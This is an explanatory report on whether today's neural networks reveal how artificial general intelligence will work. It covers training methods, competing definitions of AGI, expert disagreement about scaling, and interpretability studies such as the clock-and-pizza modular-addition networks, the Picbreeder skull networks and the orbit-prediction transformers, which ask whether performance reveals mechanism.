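# Do the abilities of today's neural networks show how artificial general intelligence will work?

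## The question and the systems it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and do roughly the whole range of intellectual work people can, including work unlike anything in its training. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by tuning them on examples. Researchers disagree about whether today's neural networks show how AGI will work. Some expect AGI to be a larger network of the present kind, and others expect it to depend on a process that nobody has built yet. The disagreement has practical consequences because much of what people know about the behaviour and safety of advanced AI comes from studying existing networks.

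In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Another neural network, an image generator, can turn the words "a lighthouse in a storm" into a picture of one. The makers of both networks began training them in much the same way, even though a proof must be correct at every step and a picture only has to look right. They collected an enormous amount of existing material, hid or spoiled part of it, and adjusted the network's weights until it could supply what was missing. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra's material included more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images, some of it the output of earlier GPT models. A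 much more capable successor that could master an unfamiliar science might share nearly everything with these two networks, or hardly anything beyond being a neural network.

### How the two networks work

Astra is a large language model (LLM), a network that its makers first train to predict text. The network turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Most LLMs use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The main operation in a transformer layer is attention. For every position in the text, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends the values in those proportions. In "Maria put the letter in the drawer and locked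 it", the blend at "it" can come largely from the value at "drawer". A further step in the layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, compares those probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the penalty, and moves every weight a little that way. Pretraining consists of repeating these steps over trillions of tokens. To write, the finished model picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

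In a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code that must pass tests, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but says most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. Astra was therefore trained to do more than imitate existing text, though imitation came first and supplied most of its knowledge. The weights normally stay fixed after training ends.

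Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a fixed process mixes each image with random noise in many small steps until only noise is left. At any step the result is √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise, where a starts near one and falls towards zero. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and is trained to predict the noise by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and the real noise. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, diffusion became popular after Ho and colleagues set the task up in this form. To generate a picture, the model reverses the process, starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step.

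The text prompt guides the noise removal. As *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains, the image's description is sometimes left out during training, so the network learns to predict noise both with and without it. When generating an image, the system amplifies the difference between the two predictions, which pushes the image towards the prompt. To save computation, the whole process often runs on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network expands at the end.

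Neither procedure specifies how to prove a theorem or how waves break around a lighthouse. Whatever the trained weights compute to handle these tasks is a learned algorithm, which training produced and nobody wrote by hand.

### Capability, mechanism, scaling and AGI

A capability is something an observer can see a system do, and a mechanism is the process inside the system that produces it. Test scores, proofs and pictures are primarily evidence of capability. Much of the dispute is about whether they are also evidence of mechanism.

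Scaling means using more parameters (roughly, weights), more data and more computation while keeping the same basic design. Much of the enthusiasm for it comes from a 2020 OpenAI paper, which reported that the performance of language models follows a power law in all three quantities, so each tenfold increase shrinks the prediction error by about the same factor. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, recalls in Fortune (2025) that some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. He objects that the measures that improved smoothly were the wrong ones.

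AGI has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition can determine the answer before any evidence is considered. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort published definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is, from anything at all to the important things humans can do.

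OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company thinks it has probably begun to reach this goal with Astra. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, borrowed from the psychology of intelligence testing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. A system's scores can vary widely between abilities. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, earned full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep acquiring new information.

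François Chollet, who devised the ARC series of reasoning tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his view that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. High scores on familiar kinds of task therefore do not establish intelligence in his sense.

By permissive definitions, AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, hold that current LLMs qualify by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they base this on the models' breadth across many domains and strong performance within them. They do not require perfection, mastery of every domain or a human way of thinking. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI"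 is imminent*, says that even the first, barely articulate LLMs were general, because predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that masters it can attempt an open-ended set of tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that even human intelligence should be called "general". They point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest human chess player, is far weaker than a modern chess program. They argue that humans adapt very well to tasks that evolution made important and hardly at all to others. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no real brain has enough of any of these. Both sides can be right, and the disagreement matters less than it seems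 if AGI has to cover only the human range of tasks.

The distinction between learning and doing matters much more. If doing many tasks well is enough, and Chen and colleagues are right about current LLMs, then those LLMs are already AGI, and it is trivially true that AGI works like present systems. The question stays open only if AGI must also be able to learn what people can learn, including things unlike its training data. This report uses "AGI" in that sense from here on.

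### Four ways AGI could resemble present systems

"AGI will work like an LLM" can mean at least four different things.

| What AGI would share | What that covers | What would end the resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| The same architecture | The fixed design of the network: its layers, their connections, how information moves through them | A design that replaces attention with something else |
| The same training recipe | The data, the objective and the rule for updating weights | Learning from trial and error alone, with no human text |
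| The same kind of learned algorithm | The procedure that the trained weights carry out | A new inner way of forming concepts or planning, even inside a transformer |
| The same broad family | A large network trained by gradient descent | Reliance on hand-built rules, or on a different way of learning |

Two systems can be alike in one of these four respects and differ in another. Some recent image generators use a transformer to predict the noise, so they share much of Astra's architecture but not its objective. Researchers could also train a network of some new design on next-token prediction. The learned algorithm is the hardest of the four to compare, because nobody designed it and researchers have to reconstruct it from the weights and the activity they produce.

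Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spent twelve years at Meta and left to found the company AMI Labs, accepts some of these resemblances and rejects others. In the paper with Goldfeder, he and the other co-authors favour self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from data that nobody has to label. LLMs are pretrained this way too. But the co-authors reject next-token prediction as the only route to advanced AI. They would rather train a network to predict a compact description of what will happen than every word or pixel of it. When a glass falls off a table, a network that predicts pixels has to predict the glint on every splinter, whereas one that predicts a description only has to represent that the glass will break. LeCun therefore expects the most capable future systems to belong to the same broad family as Astra but to differ from it in objective and probably in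 architecture. A survey asking whether AGI will resemble present AI could fairly record his view as a yes or a no.

Even the broad family of systems can be defined more broadly or narrowly. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, arranges the history as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason at length in 2024. The question is then how recent an ancestor AGI and today's LLMs would share. On this tree, the first AGI that LeCun expects would branch off after deep learning and before the transformer. Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, which would make it a more distant relative of today's LLMs.

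### The inference, premise by premise

People who move from the abilities of present networks to the nature of AGI seldom write the steps out. In full, the inference has four premises:

1. The system does tasks that take intelligence in people.
2. It does them by the kind of mechanism that general intelligence uses.
3. Scaling enlarges that mechanism, and no other is needed.
4. The first AGI will be reached by this route.

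Conclusion: AGI will work like present systems.

Premise 1 is about capability, and anyone can check it. Premise 2 links capability to mechanism. Without it, a model's success in mathematics would show that some method can produce proofs, without showing whether the same method would work for everything else people learn to do. Premise 2 also assumes that general intelligence uses one kind of mechanism. Chen and colleagues would not accept that, because they regard the human brain as only one possible design.

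Premise 3 contains two claims, one stronger than the other. Someone might agree that larger models have more of whatever smaller ones have, and still think that AGI needs something else, such as a memory that keeps changing during use. Premise 4 is a forecast about what people will build. Scaling might eventually be enough to produce AGI, but people might build it first with another design, perhaps one that LLMs helped them find.

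How strong the premises must be depends on what "work like" means. Most of premise 2 is unnecessary for concluding that AGI will be a large network trained by gradient descent, but concluding that AGI will run the same kind of learned algorithm as Astra requires all four premises in full.

### Where the systems stand and who disputes what

In December 2026 the strongest public systems are LLMs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and AI has settled several famous open problems in mathematics this year. One example of these systems is OpenAI's Astra, which was released in September and has since been updated. At its release OpenAI reported that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out unfamiliar environments for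 itself. In the same comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. That result counts against the view that LLMs only replay their training data, because the ARC tests are based on Chollet's idea of measuring how well a system picks up new skills. Astra's other scores were much lower, including 41% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. When a long programming job exceeds the amount of text that Astra can take in at once, a new feature lets it keep notes and search the earlier text, which are stored outside its weights.

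Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believes the company has reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Few people now dispute premise 1. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first made AGI a cause, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Even this complaint implies that the tasks take intelligence when people do them.

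Premise 2 has more opponents. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's view that LLMs handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence, and that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes the related argument that a truly intelligent system should be far more compact than today's models and need far less text.

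Premise 3 is the most disputed, even within the leading companies. Hassabis thinks existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation, but gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and did much to establish scaling, now says that the age of scaling has given way to another age of research. Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, compares an LLM to a net that is still full of small holes no matter how densely it is woven, and wants to join it to a system that manipulates explicit concepts. Transformer quotes all three. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he would bet on finding a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats the remark as a retreat. The remark shows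 at least some doubt about the architecture, but leaves open whether the recipe would also have to change.

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, has bet against premise 4. He expects language models to keep succeeding, but has raised over $1 billion for a company that aims to build superintelligence with systems that learn from their own experience, without human data. LeCun's company has raised a similar sum. Most people on either side stand to gain if they are right, which is a reason to give some extra weight to the doubts of Hassabis and Altman, whose companies are among those scaling hardest.

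## How different mechanisms can produce the same performance

Premise 2 holds that present systems do intellectual tasks by the kind of mechanism that general intelligence uses. The simplest support for it is their performance, since it is hard to imagine a system proving theorems and writing working programs without something like thought inside. That support fails if very different processes can produce the same answers. Philosophers have long discussed an imaginary case in which this happens, and researchers have since built small real ones.

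### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can converse sensibly with a judge for an hour, by typing, without thinking. The number of possible conversations is finite, because English has finitely many words and a person can type only so much in an hour. A huge team of programmers writes out all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. Every reply is sensible, whatever the judge types, but Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of anything clever it says,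 such as a pun.

Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity, so if it is not intelligent, intelligence depends partly on how a system arrives at its replies. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of his own skill at chess.

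Block's argument weakens the inference from performance to mechanism, but it does not show that a system must resemble a brain to be intelligent. He rules out at least one kind of inner process without requiring any particular one. He also imagines Martians who behave as people do but whose minds work quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block also describes a smaller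 version, a branching tree in which the programmers write only one reply to each remark by the judge. If the judge says 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. For comparison, a table with one entry for each weight in a neural network of ten trillion (10¹³) weights could not cover even the 10¹⁵ sentences the judge might open with.

Block answers that the size of his lookup table does not matter, because a merely conceivable machine can refute a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer for his purpose, but the table's size is still evidence about what goes on inside real systems. A real machine that replies sensibly to nearly anything cannot be relying on a table alone, because the table would be too large to build. The machine must use the same stored information for many different inputs, which means that it has picked up some of the regularities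 in them. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set a similar condition when they wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that anyone who adds such a condition has conceded his main point, because it is a condition on the inner process.

The size objection therefore rules out a pure table, but not the many mixtures of remembered cases, rules of thumb and partly general principles that lie between a table and a real grasp of a subject. Block suggests that a hybrid with a modest number of stored conversations and some conversational tricks might do as well as most people over an hour. One way to state the dispute over premise 2 is to ask whether an LLM is a vast and refined mixture of this sort.

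A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block's argument is unsound because the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This has some merit if "behaviour" is defined broadly enough. Linguists distinguish performance, what someone does on particular occasions, from competence, the underlying ability. With unlimited memory and patience, a person's competence in a language would extend to sentences of any length. The one-hour machine cannot continue a conversation past an hour, and more memory or patience would not change that. Block accepts the contrast but points out that stating it requires talking about inner mechanisms and what would happen if they had more resources. The distinction also makes failures harder to interpret. Someone who knows how to do long multiplication will still get some products wrong, so a wrong answer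 does not prove that the competence is missing.

### Two ways of adding on a circle

Nobody can list everything that happens inside an LLM, but researchers can come close for a small network that does a task as simple as modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so on a twelve-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Some of the networks had ordinary attention, while others had attention that was fixed so that it could not vary with the input.

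Both kinds of network learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle. They differed, it seemed, in what they did next. The networks with ordinary attention appeared to follow a procedure that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, now called the clock, which adds the two angles. With twelve numbers, each step round the circle is 30°. The number 10 sits at 300°, which is the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 sits at 90°, the point (0, 1). The network has only these coordinates to work with, so it gets the sum of the angles from the standard trigonometric identities:

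x = cos 300° × cos 90° − sin 300° × sin 90° = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

y = sin 300° × cos 90° + cos 300° × sin 90° = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, the position of 1. The clock procedure has to multiply one input by the other, which attention makes possible.

The networks with fixed attention seemed to take the midpoint of the two points instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which lies on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoint for 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, is (−0.68, −0.18), on the same line but on the other side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line, so the network can get the answer by finding which line the midpoint is nearest to. Each answer corresponds to two thin, opposite slices of the disc, which is why the method is called pizza. The method fails for numbers that face each other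 across the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The networks reduced this problem by using several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

The pizza procedure should give the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are further apart on the circle, and the networks with fixed attention showed this pattern. For each isolated circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in a network's design or starting weights can lead to qualitatively different algorithms, even with the same training data.

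Two 2025 papers by overlapping groups of researchers dispute this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem allows one large remainder problem to be replaced with several small ones. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, so those two remainders are enough to identify it. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to a set of candidate answers spaced round the circle, and the correct answer is the one that belongs to every group's set. The sets have blurred edges, so the method also works for a prime number such as 59, which the exact theorem cannot split into smaller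 problems. The number of groups a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of one to four layers, with and without attention.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one classed as a clock and the other as a pizza. They found nearly the same disc of midpoints in both, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons. The supposed clock also responded more weakly when the two numbers were further apart, which had been thought to distinguish the pizza. They write that the textbook clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They did find a torus in networks that received the two numbers side by side rather than added together, but they treat the disc as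 a flattened torus. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle itself as a robust regularity across studies of the task.

So the best-known example of networks learning two different algorithms for one task is now much weaker evidence. The remaining question is how finely to describe a mechanism. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract procedure to a method for searching a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures and still call by one name. Premise 2 is about a "kind" of mechanism, and two networks may count as the same kind under a coarse description but not under a fine one. But even under the coarsest useful description, neither network does what most people would do, which is add the numbers and subtract 59 if the total is 59 or more. All these procedures give the same answers to all 3,481 possible sums.

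### One skull, drawn by two networks

Networks that draw pictures showed a wider difference. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred images. Each image came from its own small network, which took the position of a point and gave its colour. The site showed a visitor 15 images, the visitor picked the most interesting ones, and the software made small random changes to their networks to produce the next 15. Nobody set a target, but over many generations visitors arrived at images of a butterfly, an apple and a skull.

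In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that produce the skull. They converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered network that carried out exactly the same computation. Then they gave a second network the same layered design, filled it with random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two networks had the same architecture and practically the same output, but one came from open-ended breeding and the other from the usual kind of training.

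One picture can show everything such a network does, and each neuron's activity also fits in one picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) notes that this gives researchers a rare view of a network's entire internal representation. In the evolved skull network, the left and right halves match from the early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show a patchwork of irregular shapes, and the skull's symmetry appears only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues call the first arrangement unified and factored, because it stores each idea once and keeps separate ideas apart. They call the patchwork "fractured entangled representation".

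To check that the difference wasn't only in appearance, Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time and watched the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. In the apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changes to the trained networks smeared the picture or broke its symmetry. The trained skull network might have had the same tidy features spread across many neurons, in which case changing single weights would miss them. So they also changed weights in random combinations, a test that should not depend on how the features line up with neurons, and found the same contrast. The contrast also persisted when they trained networks with a more standard type of neuron.

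They think the order of learning explains much of the difference. Symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, between the 20th and 36th steps, and later changes built on it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the final image, and nothing in that process favored finding symmetry first. The problem may be the fixed target rather than gradient descent itself. In a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, the same evolutionary software also produced bloated networks when it was given a fixed target image and no people chose among the results.

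The main objection is that these networks are tiny and each learned only one picture. A network that has to draw a million different skulls would gain much more from storing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues grant that more data might eventually unify representations that are fragmented when a network learns from a single example, and that the architecture of an LLM may already help. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to gradient descent, because the target was an image that breeding had happened to reach through a symmetrical design. The people who chose which images to breed also brought their own taste for faces and symmetry, and the trained network had no such guidance.

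Later work suggests that the contrast is real but not absolute. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that gradient descent does reach orderly solutions, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models made the choices. The resulting skull network fell in between. Changing its weights mostly left something that still looked like a skull, but no single weight controlled the mouth or the eyes. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that orderly networks are less prone to lose an old skill when they train on something new.

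It is much less clear whether LLMs are fractured in this way. Kumar and colleagues offer an example from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. When asked how many things a person has if they own 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 correctly answered nine in all three trials. When asked the same question about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten in all three trials. A model that used one procedure for all addition would give the same answer to both questions. GPT-4 answered both correctly. It may have learned one procedure for all objects, or it may have had enough examples to cover each kind of object separately, and its answers are not enough to tell which.

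### Accurate orbits without a law of force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a network that, unlike the skull networks, had to predict something new. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the masses of two bodies and weakens with the square of the distance between them, and the same law applied to many things besides planets. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits had also learned the mechanics behind them. Learning the mechanics would amount to having a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict how its surroundings will change.

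They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving round a star and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never met, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is a perfect score.)

The researchers tested the transformer's mechanism by looking at how it generalised from a few examples, which they took to show what it had understood. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer depended only on the physical state of the system (its masses, velocities and relative positions). They retrained a copy of the transformer on each dataset and looked at its answers for the remaining cases. A network that relied on physical state would treat two systems in similar states alike. The retrained copies often gave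 similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer to predict the strength of gravity in thousands of solar systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the transformer's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². For one sample of solar systems, the program returned a force proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and for another, cos(cos(2.19m₁)). It returned a different formula for each of the five samples, and none made physical sense. As a control, the researchers gave the true physical state to a very simple prediction method, and the program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

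A planet's path hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the orbits might not have been enough to reveal the whole law. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer two true force values from every system on which they tested it, which left only the effect of distance to work out within each system. They also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and again the search found no sensible law.

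Experiments with the board game Othello suggest why different mechanisms can produce the same performance. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed a legal next move. When researchers retrained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Training a network to predict the next move rewards it only for tracking what determines which moves are legal.

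Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to particular design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together in space, and it learned this only partly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover positions from the network's representation of the bins, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot calculate distances well, let alone a force that depends on distance.

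Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up. The model now predicted orbits well, and what it learned depended on how many past positions it received. Given a long stretch of them, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler had. When it was restricted to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

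This shows that transformers can learn a physical law. It also makes clearer that different mechanisms can produce the same performance, since changing how much of the past a network received as input was enough to change which of two correct methods it learned. By restricting the input, the researchers also built a fact about physics into the design, because under Newton's laws the next position depends only on the most recent ones.

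Vafa and colleagues gave three LLMs from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a smaller version of the force test. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, which was not named, and had to supply the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, although models of that generation could state Newton's law when asked. Either they did not recognise that the law applied, or they failed to apply it. The test was small, with five solar systems per model, and LLMs have improved a great deal since. But it shows that a model can have a law in its training data and still not use it where it applies.

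### What unfamiliar cases can settle

Testing a network on new questions is a good way to find out whether it has only memorized a table of answers. If a network learns half of the 3,481 sums and then gets the other half right, it cannot just have stored the first half, because guessing would succeed only about once in 59 tries. But no further sum can distinguish the clock method from the pizza method, or either from ordinary addition and subtraction, since all of them always give the right answer. The two skull networks likewise produce the same output at practically every pixel. In cases like these, even testing every possible input would not reveal the mechanism.

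Most real tasks are more open-ended, so a well-chosen input can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answers on easier inputs. For example, fitting an ellipse and computing gravitational force give the same path for a single planet orbiting a star. A second heavy planet nearby would pull the first off its ellipse. The ellipse-fitting procedure would then give the wrong path, but the force calculation could be extended to include the second planet's pull. The wider and more unusual the range of cases a system handles, the fewer mechanisms of a realistic size could be responsible. This is a reason to give more weight to Astra's results in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 than to a high score on a familiar kind of exam. However, those environments share a format that a developer can prepare a model for, and success in them does not show which of the remaining mechanisms produced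 it.

Researchers learn more when they change the system and observe the effects. Altering weights revealed a difference between the two skull networks, and retraining showed that a network could predict orbits well without a grasp of force. The retraining tests matter most for AGI because AGI has to be able to learn. In the Othello experiments, the networks that generalised more in line with the true board also tended to do better at learning to answer new questions about it, such as which side had more pieces on the edge. Networks that give the same answers today can therefore differ in capability when the task changes, because their mechanisms differ.

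Performance alone therefore supports only a weak form of premise 2. It can show that a system has found real regularities, but not that it has learned the algorithm general intelligence needs, because several algorithms may fit everything the system has done so far. The range of possible algorithms may be limited, however, since a theorem shows that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model, and there is evidence that separately trained networks often arrive at similar representations.

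## When performance does reveal something about mechanism

Performance across a wide range of tasks narrows down the mechanisms a system could be using. For one class of systems, researchers have proved part of what the mechanism must contain.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine could behave intelligently without an internal model of its surroundings, because it can always observe them directly. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent must contain a world model if it can meet a wide enough range of goals, in the sense that its choices alone are enough to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

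An agent in the theorem is anything that picks an action when given a goal and the history so far. The simplest goals are to reach some state eventually or at the next step. Longer goals string these together in order, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a repair robot might have to either fix a machine or find an engineer. The agent's probability of achieving a goal can fall short of the best possible agent's by at most a fraction δ, called the failure rate. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The same limit δ applies to every goal up to depth n.

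The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent always sees which state it is in.

In the proof, an experimenter extracts the model by offering the agent pairs of bets. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes a small world that illustrates this. It has five positions in a row, and a command to move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it is. Suppose that "right", given at the middle position, works with probability 0.7. An experimenter who doesn't know this number tells the agent to try the command there ten times, returning to the middle whenever it has moved away. The agent wins if it opens with a "left" and at most r of the ten tries then work, or if it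 opens with a "right" and more than r of them work. It cannot influence how the tries turn out, so its opening move shows which bet it thinks is better.

| r | Chance that at most r tries work | Chance that more than r work | Better opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect agent switches its opening between r = 6 and r = 7. The experimenter can infer from this that the success probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, because no other value would produce a switch there. With 100 tries instead of ten, the range narrows to between about 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for every action in every state gives the whole model.

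An imperfect agent may pick the worse bet when the two are nearly equal, which makes the point of switching less exact. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) at depths up to 1,000 must still have the probability right to within 0.07. Even an unreliable agent therefore needs an accurate model for long tasks.

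This doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices.

They also tested the method in a random world of 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained there failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The models they extracted were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives.

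### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes nothing about an agent's architecture or training, so it would apply to an AGI of any design that met the conditions, and it cannot show which design an AGI will have. Even a lookup table like Block's would contain a world model in the theorem's sense if it listed a good action for every goal and every history, because an experimenter could work out the probabilities from its entries. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's choices encode the model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Like Block's, such a table would be too large to build, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A model that predicts the effects of actions is an obvious way to store the information compactly.

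One could also object that the proof uses goals nobody cares about, such as making a command fail at least four times in ten, and that an agent could be excellent at useful work while handling such goals badly. Richens and colleagues answer that the proof needs only a small set of these goals and that other sets of tasks would probably work as well. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary useful tasks would.

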